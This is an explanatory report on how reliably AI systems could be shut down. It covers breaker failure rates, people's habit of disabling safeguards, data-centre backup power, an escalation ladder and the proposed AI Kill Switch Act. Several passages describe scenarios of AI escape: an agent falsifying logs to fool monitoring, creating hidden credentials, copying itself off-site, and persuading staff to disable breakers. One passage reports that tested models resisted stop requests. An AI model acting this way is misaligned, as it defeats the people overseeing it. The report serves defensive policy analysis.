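Some functions are too destructive to test often. Cutting a real pipe can damage a blowout preventer's ram, so crews test the ram by closing it in an empty well. Under Norwegian guidelines, a blowout preventer is expected to fail on fewer than one in 100 demands to seal around a pipe or to seal an open well. The guidelines set no such figure for cutting the pipe and sealing the well. Tamper responses are also too destructive to test often.

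Maintenance can cause faults in a shutdown system. In 1989, work at a US nuclear plant disabled two electronic cards, one in each half of the shutdown system. Either half should have been able to shut down the reactor alone. The reactor was already off, and staff found the problem before restarting it. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) reports that the manufacturer's card design and the plants' procedures have since changed. The risk would also be lower if the same technician didn't service both halves on the same day.

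Deliberate interference is harder to test for. Altered software might behave normally during a test and differently in an emergency, so a successful shutdown test doesn't prove that the software is unaltered. Staff would also have to compare the program with a trusted copy, using equipment that an intruder couldn't reach, though a breaker with no software doesn't need this check.

### How often reactor shutdowns work

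These cases became public because something went wrong. Nuclear operators have to report shutdowns as well as serious faults, so nuclear power is one of the few fields where anyone can also count the successes. The table gives figures for US Westinghouse reactors from Eide and colleagues and the NRC, counting both real shutdowns and tests as demands.

| Equipment and period | Failures | Demands | Failure rate |
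|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shutdown system, to 1983 | 1 | 4,975 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| Whole shutdown system, to 1995 | 1 | 10,182 | 1 in about 10,000 |
| Whole shutdown system, 1984–1995 only | 0 | 5,107 | None seen |
| Breaker mechanism, 1984–1995 | 0 | 13,546 | None seen |
| Undervoltage device, 1984–1995 | 2 | 9,856 | 1 in about 4,900 |
| Shunt trip, 1984–1995 | 8 | 13,048 | 1 in about 1,600 |

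The only failure of the whole system was at Salem. Counting Salem's two failed shutdowns separately would double the failure rate through 1995 to about 1 in 5,000 demands. Boiling-water reactors have a similar record, with one failure in 8,119 demands, at Browns Ferry. Even 1 in 5,000 is less than a twentieth of the failure rate of the single breaker with annual tests in the earlier calculation, which fails on about 1 in 230 demands.

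These rates explain why serious cases are rare. If about 100 reactors each have four automatic shutdowns a year and one shutdown in 10,000 fails, there will be a failure somewhere about every 25 years. Plants had fewer automatic shutdowns by the late 1990s, and at that lower number a failure would occur about every 200 years.

The shunt trip, which worked at Salem, failed more often in these records than the undervoltage device. It is still worth having because the two devices work in different ways. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same breaker only about once in eight million demands.

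Common-cause failures make the whole system much less reliable than that. Eide and colleagues used a model that combined the failure rates of all the parts and estimated that the automatic system fails about once in 45,000 demands. Common causes account for about 95 per cent of that risk. Nearly half of it comes from the pair of cards that maintenance work disabled in 1989. The breakers contribute less than 10 per cent, although most earlier studies had predicted that they would be the main problem.

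Including the operators reduces the estimated failure rate by about three-quarters, to about 1 in 180,000, mainly because the manual control bypasses those two cards. The estimate assumes that operators respond correctly 99 per cent of the time when they can see a shutdown signal, and half the time when they can't. A separate manual shutdown route could help an AI developer in the same way, but an operator deceived by the AI system might do much worse.

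The model's figure is more favourable than the direct count, partly because it leaves out Salem and Browns Ferry. The NRC points out that it may also omit kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Eide and colleagues give an uncertainty range of about 1 in 17,500 to 1 in 170,000. The NRC expects that narrowing this range will take many more years of operation because failures are so rare.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a breaker fails less than once in 10,000 demands, an AI developer would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. With 100 identical breakers tested weekly, that would take nearly six years. Developers could finish sooner by pooling their results, as nuclear plants do, provided they used similar equipment and reported every failure, including those where someone stopped the machine by hand a few seconds later.

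## Surveys and field studies of people disabling safety devices

Even a circuit breaker that fails only once in 10,000 demands gives no protection while disconnected. Factory workers disable safety devices often enough that Germany's accident insurers have surveyed the problem twice. In the United States, researchers have filmed drivers getting used to a device meant to keep their attention on the road.

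### How many devices people disable

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reported that people had disabled just under 37 per cent of the protective devices on machines in metalworking companies, permanently or some of the time. These devices include fixed guards and doors that stop the machine when someone opens them. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from the insurers' federation DGUV, says the study "revealed" this, but nobody had counted the devices.

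The figure is an estimate from 940 people who filled in a short questionnaire in 2004, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65 per cent were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. A full count would have meant visiting about 133,000 companies, which the researchers expected to take the inspectors years.

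To find out why people disabled the devices, inspectors completed a second, longer questionnaire, with the operator if possible, about 202 machines with disabled devices. This sample can't show how common the practice is, because it contains no machines with working devices. It probably also underrepresents altered software, which is harder to spot than a missing guard.

DGUV's later survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and recruited 839 respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media. They estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17.2 per cent. The drop from 37 per cent doesn't show an improvement, because the earlier figure was a share of devices in metalworking, not of machines in all industries. In wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6 per cent. Still, 57 per cent of respondents thought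 the practice had become less common over the previous decade, while 19 per cent thought it had become more common.

People who answer a survey about disabled safety devices may be unusually worried about them, so both estimates could be too high. But even if the true share of machines with permanently disabled safety devices were a third of DGUV's figure, it would be about 3 per cent. In the earlier calculation, hidden faults left the annually tested breaker out of order only 0.44 per cent of the time. If people disabled breakers as often as they disable factory guards, tampering would be a much bigger cause of failure than hardware faults.

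### Drivers who learned the timing of an alarm

Some cars can steer and control their speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road. An attention monitor, much like a railway vigilance device, sounds an alarm if the driver seems to have stopped watching. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a Tesla to 14 drivers for a month each. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

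Fourteen drivers who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot drove 12,161 miles with it on and received 3,858 alerts. If a driver didn't respond, the alerts became more insistent. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
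| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond, although the last two columns alone would suggest that they were becoming more attentive. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended than they had at first. A brief response was enough to end an alert, so they did not need to disable the monitor.

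The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the alerts, not over whole trips, and didn't measure the effect on crashes.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers also paid less attention when using Volvo's similar system. It followed 29 drivers in three groups, each driver for four weeks. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had made the alarms more urgent, but its drivers were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The new alarms may not have caused this, because the researchers had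 also changed how they recruited and trained the drivers.

Longer studies could show whether these habits last. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, some of them over 18 months.

### When disabling becomes normal

The evidence most directly supports lost output as a motive. When Apfeld and colleagues asked 940 respondents why people disabled devices, 43 per cent of the answers concerned time (faster work, pressure to perform, or higher production), and about another 15 per cent concerned convenience. Among the operators of the 202 machines, about a quarter said disabling the device sped up the work, and a similar share said it let them see what the machine was doing.

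Awkward design often leaves operators with no good alternative to disabling safety devices. Operators had disabled devices on 100 of the 202 machines for automatic running, and 60 of those 100 had no safe way to do the manual work that the job still required. Of the 82 machines with devices disabled for set-up and other special tasks, 63 had no safe way to do the work. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise blames most cases on protection that doesn't suit the work, so that workers experience it as harassment. DGUV's respondents most often said that people disabled devices for fault-finding, set-up and repair.

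People leave safety devices disabled partly because nothing visibly goes wrong. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that after a thousand uneventful days, people conclude that nothing ever happens. Operators could usually restore the device quickly, but in 69 per cent of cases where they had disabled it for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic running.

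Managers often know that safety devices have been disabled. In about 60 per cent of the cases in the 2006 study, the company tolerated the disabled device, and 83 per cent of operators saw a benefit for the company in disabling it. In the later survey, half of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the question. A manager can't tolerate a disabled device in a company that has none, so companies with few cases are less likely to count as tolerant.

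There is less evidence that spurious trips lead people to disable safety devices than their reputation suggests, since neither German survey reported them as a separate motive. The smartcards are a clearer case, because their operating system stopped using a sensor that gave false alarms. About half of the Tesla alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so those drivers had reason to see them as false. Even so, people accept some nuisance. Torque News reports that in an IIHS survey of car owners, the vast majority of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful.

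A reminder delays a driver by only a second or two, though, while a spurious trip can stop a factory for hours. If a pair of breakers trips spuriously twice a year and a real demand comes once in 20 years, staff who assume every trip is false will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A proposal to disconnect the breakers will then sound reasonable.

### Devices that leave the work alone

People have less reason to disable a safety device they hardly notice. In DGUV's survey, 45 per cent of respondents said people disabled movable guards frequently or permanently, but only 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches in. Light barriers can't replace every guard, because some guards also catch flying fragments.

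Another remedy is to give each task a safe method. EU machinery rules, as quoted by IBF Solutions, which sells machinery-safety software, require protective devices to be hard to bypass but still allow essential work, if possible without being disabled. A safe method isn't enough if it is slow or awkward. Of the 100 machines with devices disabled for automatic running, 40 already had a safe method for manual work. These 40 included 12 lathes and milling machines, and the device slowed the work on seven of those 12.

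Buyers could catch many such problems before a machine arrives. In about half of the 202 cases, the company had ignored the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when it bought the machine. A workaround also hides the design fault that led to it. As long as operators can keep the machine running, nobody complains to the manufacturer, so the next model may have the same fault.

Some cars switch off their automatic steering when the driver touches the wheel, while others let the driver make small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to shared steering were more willing to take an active role in difficult situations. In this online survey of 1,260 owners, they were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel then, according to Autobody News. What people say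 they would do may not match how they drive, and drivers who buy different brands may differ in other ways.

Penalties may also work. Lockouts in the Tesla study fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, and Mueller and colleagues consider them an effective deterrent. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip.

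Among DGUV's respondents, 72 per cent favoured "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, and 67 per cent favoured a clear commitment from management. These are informed opinions, but a stronger test would be to change the devices in some factories, leave them unchanged in similar factories, and inspect both groups a year later.

### What this suggests for AI data centres

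Neither the surveys nor the driving studies covered AI computing, so applying their findings to it requires inference. The financial motive to disable shutdown devices would probably be strong. If a cluster of 100,000 chips earns $2 per chip per hour and a spurious trip stops it for six hours, each trip costs $1.2 million in lost revenue. With two breakers, either of which can cut the power, and two spurious trips a year in total, the annual cost is $2.4 million.

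Two-of-three voting would weaken this motive. With one spurious trip a decade, as in the earlier estimate, the average cost would fall to $120,000 a year.

Staff have less reason to resent a main breaker than a factory guard, because a machine operator may have to work around a guard many times a day, while a breaker doesn't get in the way until it trips. Expiring licences and monitoring tools that pause jobs would interrupt normal work more often than a breaker, so staff would have more reason to resent them. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it turned off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Like many of the German machines, the test had no safe mode that suited the job.

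Many machine operators disable guards even though they risk injuring their own hands. Data-centre staff who disconnect a breaker would mostly put other people at risk, so they would have even less personal reason to keep it connected.

If staff disconnect a breaker for one 12-hour shift each month, it is out of service for 144 hours a year, compared with an average of 38 hours from hidden faults. Making each bypass expire at the end of the shift would prevent the most common lapse in the German study, leaving a device disabled after the task was finished. Staff could also report the total hours to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the cluster's output. Without such limits, disabling a safety device can lead to an accident like the Southall train crash.

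### When the machine supplies the reasons

In the 2006 study, 14 per cent of operators said that others expected them to disable safety devices, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown them that it was possible. Unlike a metal press, a capable AI system could add its own encouragement without having to lie. It could point out that the breaker had tripped four times for no reason, that the project was two days late, and that the next proof test could wait until Monday. The staff might already be thinking the same things.

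No AI system is publicly known to have persuaded staff to disable a physical shutdown mechanism. But in the 63,000-trial test, some models that ignored verified requests to stop wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work. Factory workers gave much the same reason for disabling guards, and a manager with a deadline may find it convincing whether it comes from a worker or an AI system.

The AI system might also produce the figures that people use to judge the shutdown device. If it writes the maintenance reports, it can affect how often a breaker appears to have tripped without cause. Staff would need a separate record of trips and their causes, kept on equipment that the system can't alter.

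Operators could forbid the system to comment on its own shutdown mechanism, but they would lose useful warnings of hidden faults. A better rule might be to accept these warnings and stop the system while people check or repair the breaker. The system then couldn't gain unprotected running time by raising a doubt, honest or not. Staff would still have a reason to skip the rule because stopping the system loses computing time, so someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline should enforce it.

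## Cutting power to a data centre

Engineers design data centres to keep the computers running through any ordinary power failure. An official who wants to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity therefore has to disable the backup power equipment too, and US law provides no quick way to do so.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes high-voltage power from the utility, often over two separate lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and large breakers divide the supply among the halls. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which contains batteries, and distribution units before reaching the racks. Regulators beside each chip reduce it to about one volt.

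If the utility's supply fails, a data centre's batteries take over at once. They usually last only minutes, but that is long enough for diesel generators to start, and these can run for as long as they have fuel. Some AI data centres also have their own gas turbines.

The effect of opening a breaker therefore depends on where it is. Opening one on the utility's side of the batteries only triggers the backup supply. If a site has 48 hours of fuel, its chips could keep running for that long after the utility disconnects it, or longer if a fuel tanker arrives. Opening the breakers between the batteries and the racks does stop the chips, but a building has many of them. A rack also often has two supplies, either of which is enough to keep it running.

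Suppose staff have to open 200 breakers to stop a cluster, and each has a 0.0044 probability of failing on demand, the figure calculated earlier for annual tests. If the faults are unrelated, there is about a 59 per cent chance that at least one breaker sticks and some racks keep running. Opening the others would still end a training run that needs the whole cluster, but it might not stop a finished model that fits on one rack. A single master breaker after the batteries would fail far less often, but designers avoid one because a fault in it would stop the whole building.

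Backup equipment decays too. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in the power AI computing draws are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. But a shutdown plan can't rely on a generator failing to start. Operators also have more reason to repair a generator than a cut-off, because a generator that fails in a storm can cost them money.

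### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have a red button that cuts power to the equipment, including power from the backup batteries. Its main purpose is to protect firefighters and anyone getting an electric shock.

On the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list (NANOG, 2021), Stephen Satchell described how the power-off button worked in data centres where he had been employed. Pressing it opened a contactor, a heavy electrically operated switch, which turned off every circuit in a breaker panel. Lights, ordinary sockets and door locks stayed on. To restore power, staff turned off all the breakers, reset the contactor and then turned the breakers on one at a time. Another member recalled that the button also stopped the temperature and humidity controls, so these buttons differ in what they turn off.

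Pressing such a button is the closest equivalent in a data centre to pulling a plug. If only wires connect the button to the contactor, an AI system that controls every computer in the room still can't block the signal. But the button may not be fail-safe. Satchell called the contactor "normally closed", which usually means that it stays closed until a control current opens it. A broken control wire would then disable the button without any sign. The shunt trips at Salem had the same weakness, because they also needed power to work.

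People also press the button by mistake. It is often near an exit, where a visitor can confuse it with the door release, so many operators put a cover over it. Pressing it stops every computer in the room, and restarting them can take hours.

The US National Electrical Code gives operators two ways to avoid installing an emergency disconnect button. The code requires one only in computer rooms that use its special, more relaxed wiring rules, so an operator can follow the ordinary rules instead. Since 2011, the code has also exempted some critical computer systems that use the relaxed rules. To qualify, the operator needs smoke detection, fire suppression, an approved procedure for cutting the power, and qualified staff who are always available to guide emergency crews.

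This exemption relies on staff instead of a device. That is reasonable for fires, because the staff want the fire out as much as the firefighters do. It is less suitable for stopping an AI system, because the staff may be deceived or may want the system to keep running.

### Data centres that left the grid

Colgan and colleagues' Brown University paper refers to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An incident in northern Virginia in July 2024 shows how this can happen. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, found that a fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres' own protective equipment then moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, to backup power.

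In a more recent case, the grid lost more than 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia, about twice as much as in the earlier loss. Owens (2026) calls for new reliability rules in response, in the opinion article *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*. To a grid operator, a data centre that switches to its generators looks much like one that has shut down, so confirming a shutdown would require a power meter between the batteries and the racks.

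A sudden disconnection can also affect people outside the building. 404 Media reported that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states. Officials who wanted to disconnect several large data centres at once would have to consider the effect on the rest of the grid.

The US government already tells data centres to leave the grid, but it does so to save electricity for other customers. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, July 2026) reported that the Department of Energy wanted East Coast sites to free up electricity for air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported that an October order allowed large power users to be moved to backup supplies if needed to prevent blackouts. These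 measures leave the data centres' computers running and give operators practice in operating without the grid.

### Six steps, with the power cut last

Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI system. Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
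| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and the data-centre operator | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough |
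| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In the example used to illustrate the ladder, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments from them. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates new credentials for itself, and nobody has a full list of them. The model's developer can't step in because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

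Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in an emergency that threatened a whole country. Officials would probably have to follow the law if there were only a few hundred victims and the company denied that anything was wrong.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, the backup supply, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

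Heatmap News (2026), in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI*, explains that grid rules don't anticipate a computing facility that can harm people thousands of miles away, or a sudden need to disconnect an industrial site. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent might have copied itself by then.

A court order to the data-centre operator could be more useful than one to the utility, provided the operator obeyed it. The utility can only cut the grid supply, which leaves the batteries and backup generators able to power the servers. The operator can cut off both by opening the breakers between the batteries and the servers.

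### When the system can move

A power cut is unlikely to stop a system that moves to hardware outside the data centre before anyone can order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

If a model's files take up one terabyte, copying them elsewhere takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about 22 hours over one limited to 100 megabits per second. If a court needs two days to issue an order, the copy would finish before the order at either speed. But at the slower speed, the data centre's staff would have most of a day to notice the transfer and stop it, so limiting outgoing traffic might help more than installing a faster breaker.

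An agent may be able to leave a data centre without copying the model it runs on. The program that directs the agent, along with its notes and passwords, can be small enough to copy in a second. The copy could then use a similar model that another company hosts. Cutting power to the original data centre would not affect the copy, and investigators would have to find both the program and the account it was using.

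Stopping a system that had already spread around the world might require much more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer (2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. A nuclear explosion far above the ground can produce such a pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Both the pulse and the internet shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services far from any computer running the AI system.

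*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system that acts on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues use this definition and distinguish loss of control from deliberate misuse and from ordinary breakdowns, where officials can order an owner to act. Officials may not know at first which of these they are dealing with.

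### The cost of a broad cut-off

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the more any kind of AI kill switch turns off, the more it harms people uninvolved in the incident. A network block can cover one address or many, and a power cut can cover one chip or a whole data centre.

In the Brown University example, the agent runs in a building that the company shares with other tenants. If the agent uses 10 of the building's 1,000 racks, cutting power to the building would also stop the 990 racks it doesn't use. The operator could instead open the breakers for those 10 racks, but only if someone knew which racks they were. Good records of where each system runs would make a shutdown quicker and less harmful.

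Broad cut-offs are likely to become more harmful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone is making that dependence safe. Hospitals and utilities that rely on a model could limit the harm from a shutdown by keeping a fallback that runs on different computers and practising with it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

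The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would make AI companies responsible for maintaining a shutdown capability and let the federal government order them to use it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal in mid-November.

The bill would require companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
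- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut it down

Companies could do all four in software, without a power switch or a chip-level lock.

A company is covered if it offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The current definitions would probably exclude the mid-sized company in the Brown University example. They might cover the model's developer, but the developer has no control over the agent.

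The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its behaviour from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. The bill doesn't clearly allow an order when an incident is only about to happen.

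Another gap is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during a test, so a company could argue that such an incident was exempt. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test. Lieu's text is dated 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents, so its drafters could not have known about the full incident.

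After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data. This would make confirmation, the last of the five shutdown steps, a legal requirement. The bill requires the company to confirm "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline in minutes or hours.

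### A duty without a routine test

The bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to test it routinely, so the first full test could be a real emergency. Regulators might require tests when they write the detailed rules, or recommend them in the voluntary standards that the bill calls for.

The bill also forgives a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that tests often and reports what it finds, but the 30-day deadline may never start for a company that never tests, because it may never discover the defect.

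Thirty days is a long time for a repair, even for a company that tests every month. With one hidden fault per million hours and immediate repairs, the average probability of failure on demand would be about 0.0004. If each repair took the full 30 days and the system kept running, the probability would be about 0.0011, three times as high.

The cost of testing is modest. In the earlier example, stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips for six hours cost $1.2 million in lost revenue. Four such tests a year would cost $4.8 million, or less if staff combined them with maintenance. Testing one hall at a time would be cheaper still, but someone would also have to check that an order to stop everything reached every hall.

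### Would the fines work?

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, or about $137 million a day. The higher fine is about 15 per cent of that daily revenue.

Paying the fine would look cheaper for OpenAI than obeying an order that stopped all its services, but obeying would be cheaper if the order affected less than 15 per cent of its revenue. The comparison is rough because revenue isn't profit, and a company that defied an emergency order could also lose customers and face legal action from the government.

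The same fine would hurt a smaller company much more. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. The fine is therefore most threatening to the smallest companies the bill covers, but the largest ones probably run more of the systems that officials would want to stop. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this mismatch.

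### California and the United Kingdom

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the bill's critics, and that a June 2025 report on AI policy for the state did not mention a kill switch.

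Newsom's position had changed by November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and independent testers would examine the models during training, development and deployment. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could limit AI systems that design their own successors.

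These recommendations come closer to a testing duty than the federal bill does. How much they would require depends on what "verified" means, since an inspector could verify a protocol by reading it or by watching staff turn off a working cluster. The announcement gives no interval between tests. Newsom has signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, so the state may soon have people who could verify the protocols.

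The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. A state order would probably have to go through the companies, because California's utilities can't disconnect data centres in other states.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, September 2026) reported that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection quoted in the headline is that Britain would still be exposed to systems built in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch, because a British order could still stop a dangerous system in a British data centre.

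### Who should be able to order a shutdown

The first argument for giving government the power to cut electricity to a data centre is that AI companies have a conflict of interest, since most of the harm from a failed shutdown may fall on other people. Newsom compares leaving AI companies to regulate themselves to letting the fox guard the henhouse.

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* doubts that people inside a company would press the shutdown button even if it worked. Its example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. That dispute was about a person, so it is only indirect evidence about shutting down a machine, but it shows how quickly employees and investors can put pressure on people with the formal authority to make an unpopular decision.

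Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would stop a system without waiting for a human decision. An automatic stop could act much faster than a government. But OpenAI would still decide what counts as severe, and outsiders could not stop a system that the company wanted to keep running.

Governments could misuse a shutdown power. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* argues that a power held by too few people is open to political or commercial abuse, while one spread among too many is useless in an emergency. The history of electricity law gives some support to the first worry. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies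 to keep ageing coal plants open. A president could similarly use an AI shutdown power against a company that had displeased the government.

Officials could also make an honest mistake. Under the federal bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime. If a mistaken order stopped all of OpenAI's services for those seven days, the company would lose about $960 million in revenue, and its customers would be harmed too. But suspending the order during an appeal would be worse, because a dangerous system could keep running for a week.

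The bill also requires orders to be proportionate, and the Secretary must report each one to Congress. Companies can ask a federal appeals court to review an order. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. These limits would make a mistaken or politically motivated order easier to reverse, but a court might take months to rule.

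Hackers could also target a government switch, as NVIDIA has argued about switches built into chips. The risk is greatest if officials can stop many systems remotely through one network. It is smaller if they can only send an order to people at the data centre, who check that it is genuine and press a local button. That would take longer and depend on those people being willing to act.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, opens with a scenario in which an AI system attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people responsible for it. The four capabilities in the bill might all fail in that situation if they relied on the same passwords. A hard-wired button that cuts power between the batteries and the servers would still work, if the building had one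 and someone on site had the authority to press it.

Colgan and colleagues' main criticism of current proposals is that they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. The federal bill does this, specifying the appeals process to the hour but leaving the shutdown equipment almost entirely to later rules. A law could fill the gap by requiring large data centres to have a tested cut-off between the batteries and the servers, a named person on every shift who can operate it, and records of which racks each system uses. These requirements would not stop a copy of the system in another country, but they would make an order to shut down a known building much more likely to work.
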